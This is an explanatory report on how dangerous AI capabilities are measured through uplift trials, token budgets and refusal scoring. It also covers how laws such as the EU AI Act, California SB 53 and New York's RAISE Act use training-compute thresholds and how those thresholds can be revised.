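Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving a model to some people and withholding it from others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of tasks that together resemble a virology workflow.

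Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the set, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

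So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rate runs from about nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher, and a six-point gain would nearly double the rate. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference.

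As a precaution, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High for biology, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The trial doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary, since it could have missed a large effect and its comparison group could use the 2025 internet, not just the tools available in 2021.

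The result does raise doubts about what written tests measure. Astra scored 56% on a written test of virology troubleshooting in 2026, and human specialists had averaged 22%. Answering such questions is only one part of laboratory work, and a novice may fail at another part.

The trial provides little evidence about models as capable as those of late 2026, or about help for experts. A determined group could also practise longer than the participants did.

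### How tools and computing budget change a score

Published cyber results depend on how much work the tester lets the model do. Testers usually limit this with a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated company network in which a complete operation takes 32 steps. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. These are results at 100 million tokens:

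| Model | Average steps completed | Complete operations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

A score measured with a small token budget can become out of date even if the model doesn't change. If the price of tokens falls by a factor of ten, an attacker who could afford 10 million tokens can now afford 100 million. OpenAI accepts in its framework that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

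Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold based on this network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed entire operations at a rate distinguishable from zero, given a fixed budget, fixed tools and a preset number of attempts. They want the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky success does not cross the threshold, but with the kind of interval they chose, one success always does. A model that completes 5% of its attempts therefore has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and 64% in 20.

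A result of zero is not very reassuring either, because ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

The token budget can change which model looks more dangerous. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used similar numbers of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher maximum score, 30.3% compared with 22.1%, which it reached by using far more tokens.

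Differences in tools make comparisons harder still. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own programming tool and GPT-5.2 Thinking in Irregular's software. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The tools may account for some of the difference, so the results don't show that the older model was more capable.

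How refusals are scored can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. On a 60-question biology test with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if its refusals are counted as correct answers. OpenAI counts them as correct to avoid underestimating a model's knowledge, but this also gives credit for questions the model might have got wrong.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

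Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's model keeps its High or Critical classification even if its safeguards change.

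The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use another model. They also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work. If criminals already had an equally capable open model, the limits would hardly affect them but would still block that work.

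Critics fear a race to the bottom. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions for triggering safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits this race only slightly. Suppose that three developers' safeguards stop 99%, 95% and 80% of harmful requests. If the first two relax theirs to 81%, both are still stricter than the third, but the first developer's model now answers 19% of harmful requests instead of 1%.

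Whether this increases total harm depends on how easily attackers can switch models. If the third model is just as capable and anyone can use it, the other two developers' stricter safeguards were preventing little harm. If it is weaker, more expensive or harder to obtain, relaxing those safeguards gives attackers help they could not easily get before. A shared minimum standard would reduce the pressure to relax safeguards, but Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can enforce one across companies.

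OpenAI did not mention the clause when it announced Astra's classification, and strengthened its safeguards instead. To invoke the clause, OpenAI would have to show that a rival's model had reached the same level, even though the rival might have tested it with different tools and a different token budget. OpenAI could test an open-weight model itself, but a model available only through a rival's servers would be harder to assess because its safeguards could hide the ability OpenAI needed to measure.

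## Training-compute thresholds in law

A law that covers many AI developers can't easily use a capability test as its threshold, because companies test their models with different tools and token budgets. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have instead chosen training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

### Counting operations before a model exists

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format that computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Developers can estimate how many operations a training run will take from a rule of thumb:

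training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same figure.

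A developer therefore knows roughly which side of a threshold a model will fall on before there is a model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds because they can prompt a risk assessment before training starts. It adds that they burden few companies, because only a handful can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

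Outsiders find compute much harder to measure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Some well-known figures are outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-5. That is below a threshold of 10²⁶, but the model would be above it if the true figure were a little over 50% higher.

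### What crossing a threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the same number (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

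| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

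Both state laws add a revenue threshold. A developer above 10²⁶ operations whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

None of these rules bars a developer from releasing a model just because training it took too many operations. In California, the developer must publish its report by the time of release but doesn't need permission to release the model. New York comes closer to a release gate, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers matters such as the company's name, owners and contact details, so a developer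 could meet the condition just as easily if its model were dangerous.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission decides case by case whether to use these powers, and training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations does not by itself keep it off the market.

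Some proposed international treaties would ban some training runs outright, based on how much compute they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four limit total training compute to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Better algorithms and more computation in use

If algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose that efficiency triples every year. An ability that once took 10²⁵ operations then takes 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three years. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

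| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 times | 8.0 × 10²² |

Anthropic's example of a normal year of progress also uses a threefold gain in efficiency. Comparing two real models gives a similar rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. If the two were equally capable, efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.9 a year.

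DeepSeek-V3 was probably the more capable model, which would make the true gain larger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes it as still near the state of the art in August 2025. But one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate. If that estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.3.

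GPT-4 is above the EU's training-compute threshold for presuming systemic risk, while DeepSeek-V3, a newer and stronger model, is below it.

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it is used, either to reason at greater length or to produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. That reduction would take a model from exceeding every threshold in the table above to exceeding none. The paper also finds that neither the EU's Act nor the revoked US order imposes any duty based on computation at the time of use.

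Adding this computation to the training total would not solve the problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 405 billion parameters performs roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ operations on 100 million tokens, the larger budget in the simulated network attacks described earlier. That is about 1/470,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. The tenfold budget increase that helped models in those attacks would barely change the total, so a law would need to measure use separately.

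The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, as well as the compute used in the original training run. They also count integer operations, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

### Cheaper hardware and larger training runs

As hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that training requirements have grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.0 a year since 2016. At that rate, a developer that trains a model with 10²⁴ operations today would reach 10²⁵ in 2.1 to 2.6 years.

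*An International Agreement* estimates that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Only some exceeded the EU's threshold. If all their developers increased their training compute at the rate above, at least 50 models would exceed it by early 2028, though the number could be lower if a developer replaced several of these models with a single successor. Many would be far behind the best models of that time.

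Unlike a compute threshold, a spending threshold becomes harder to reach as computation gets cheaper. New York's original act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. If the price of computation halves, a run of 10²⁶ operations that used to cost $100 million will cost $50 million. More companies can then afford to exceed the compute threshold, but a company that trains the same models as before may drop below the spending threshold.

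Whether a compute threshold has become too high or too low therefore depends on its purpose. Suppose lawmakers set it at 10²⁵ to catch models with a certain dangerous ability. If efficiency triples every year, they have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years to catch the same ability. If they wanted to catch only the largest training runs, and the compute those runs use grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.0 a year, they have to raise it to between 1.4 × 10²⁶ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ over the same period. The two new thresholds differ by a factor of several hundred.

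### Who can change the number

The EU's border rules fix an error rate and allow the score threshold to change, whereas all these compute laws fix the compute threshold itself and need a procedure for changing it.

The European Commission has the widest powers. Under Article 51 it must amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this through delegated acts, secondary legislation that doesn't require Parliament to pass a new law. The wording doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. "State of the art" suggests raising it to follow the frontier, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

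As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. At 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer cover GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B or, by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5.

The Commission can also correct individual cases without changing the threshold. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the presumption is meant to catch. It could use this power on an unusually efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. A developer above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European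 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

California's procedure is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly. The law does not let a regulator designate a single model, as the Commission can, although the Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks.

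In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking powers as broad. They cover implementation and additional reporting, but the act doesn't expressly allow the office to replace the 10²⁶ compute threshold.

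New York's original act also covered some models that had cost more than $5 million in compute and had abilities similar to those of frontier models. This criterion was aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The amendments of March 2026 aligned the act with California's law and removed the criterion, which weakened the act's coverage of efficient models. Companies now face nearly the same definitions in both states, but a distilled model can have frontier abilities and remain outside both laws.

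California may soon attach heavier consequences to its AI rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that the state published on 18 November 2026. They include baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Standards for all developers would make the compute threshold less important. But if the state used that threshold to decide which developers face the stricter powers, classification errors would matter more than they do now, because a company wrongly included today mainly has to publish documents.

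### A first filter or a definition of the frontier

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that the thresholds need only select models for closer review. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose treating compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". They would sort AI systems into tiers by capability, autonomy, area of use and safety, and assign each system to the highest tier that any of these indicates. High compute could then bring a model under stricter rules, but low compute could not exempt a model that scored high on a test of dangerous abilities.

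*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests should not be the main trigger because they can't cover every risk, but that regulators could use the results to adjust the compute threshold. For instance, if several models just below the threshold showed a dangerous ability, regulators would have a reason to lower it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by performance rather than training compute. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best ones by at most a year across a wide range of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. These definitions keep up with the frontier without anyone amending a compute threshold, and they cover efficient models and those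 that improve by computing for longer at inference.

If a rule defines frontier models as those that outscore the best model from a year earlier, the number it covers depends on the pace of progress, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the best model a year ago scored 150 on some index. If five current models score 148, 152, 155, 160 and 165, four count as frontier models. If progress has been slow and the five score 140, 145, 149, 151 and 152, only two count. A specialised biology model could also be dangerous but score too low on general benchmarks to be covered, so Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

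A relative definition has a more basic weakness if the aim is to prevent harm. A model that can help a novice make a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear, but within a year or two it may no longer count as a frontier model. The definition is better suited to deciding which companies should undergo audits and publish information about the newest abilities.

California's Department of Technology will have to weigh these options in its first recommendations. SB 53 directs it to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they begin training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well. Relative performance may be easier for outsiders to verify, because anyone with access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it, but only the developer knows for certain how many operations went into training it.
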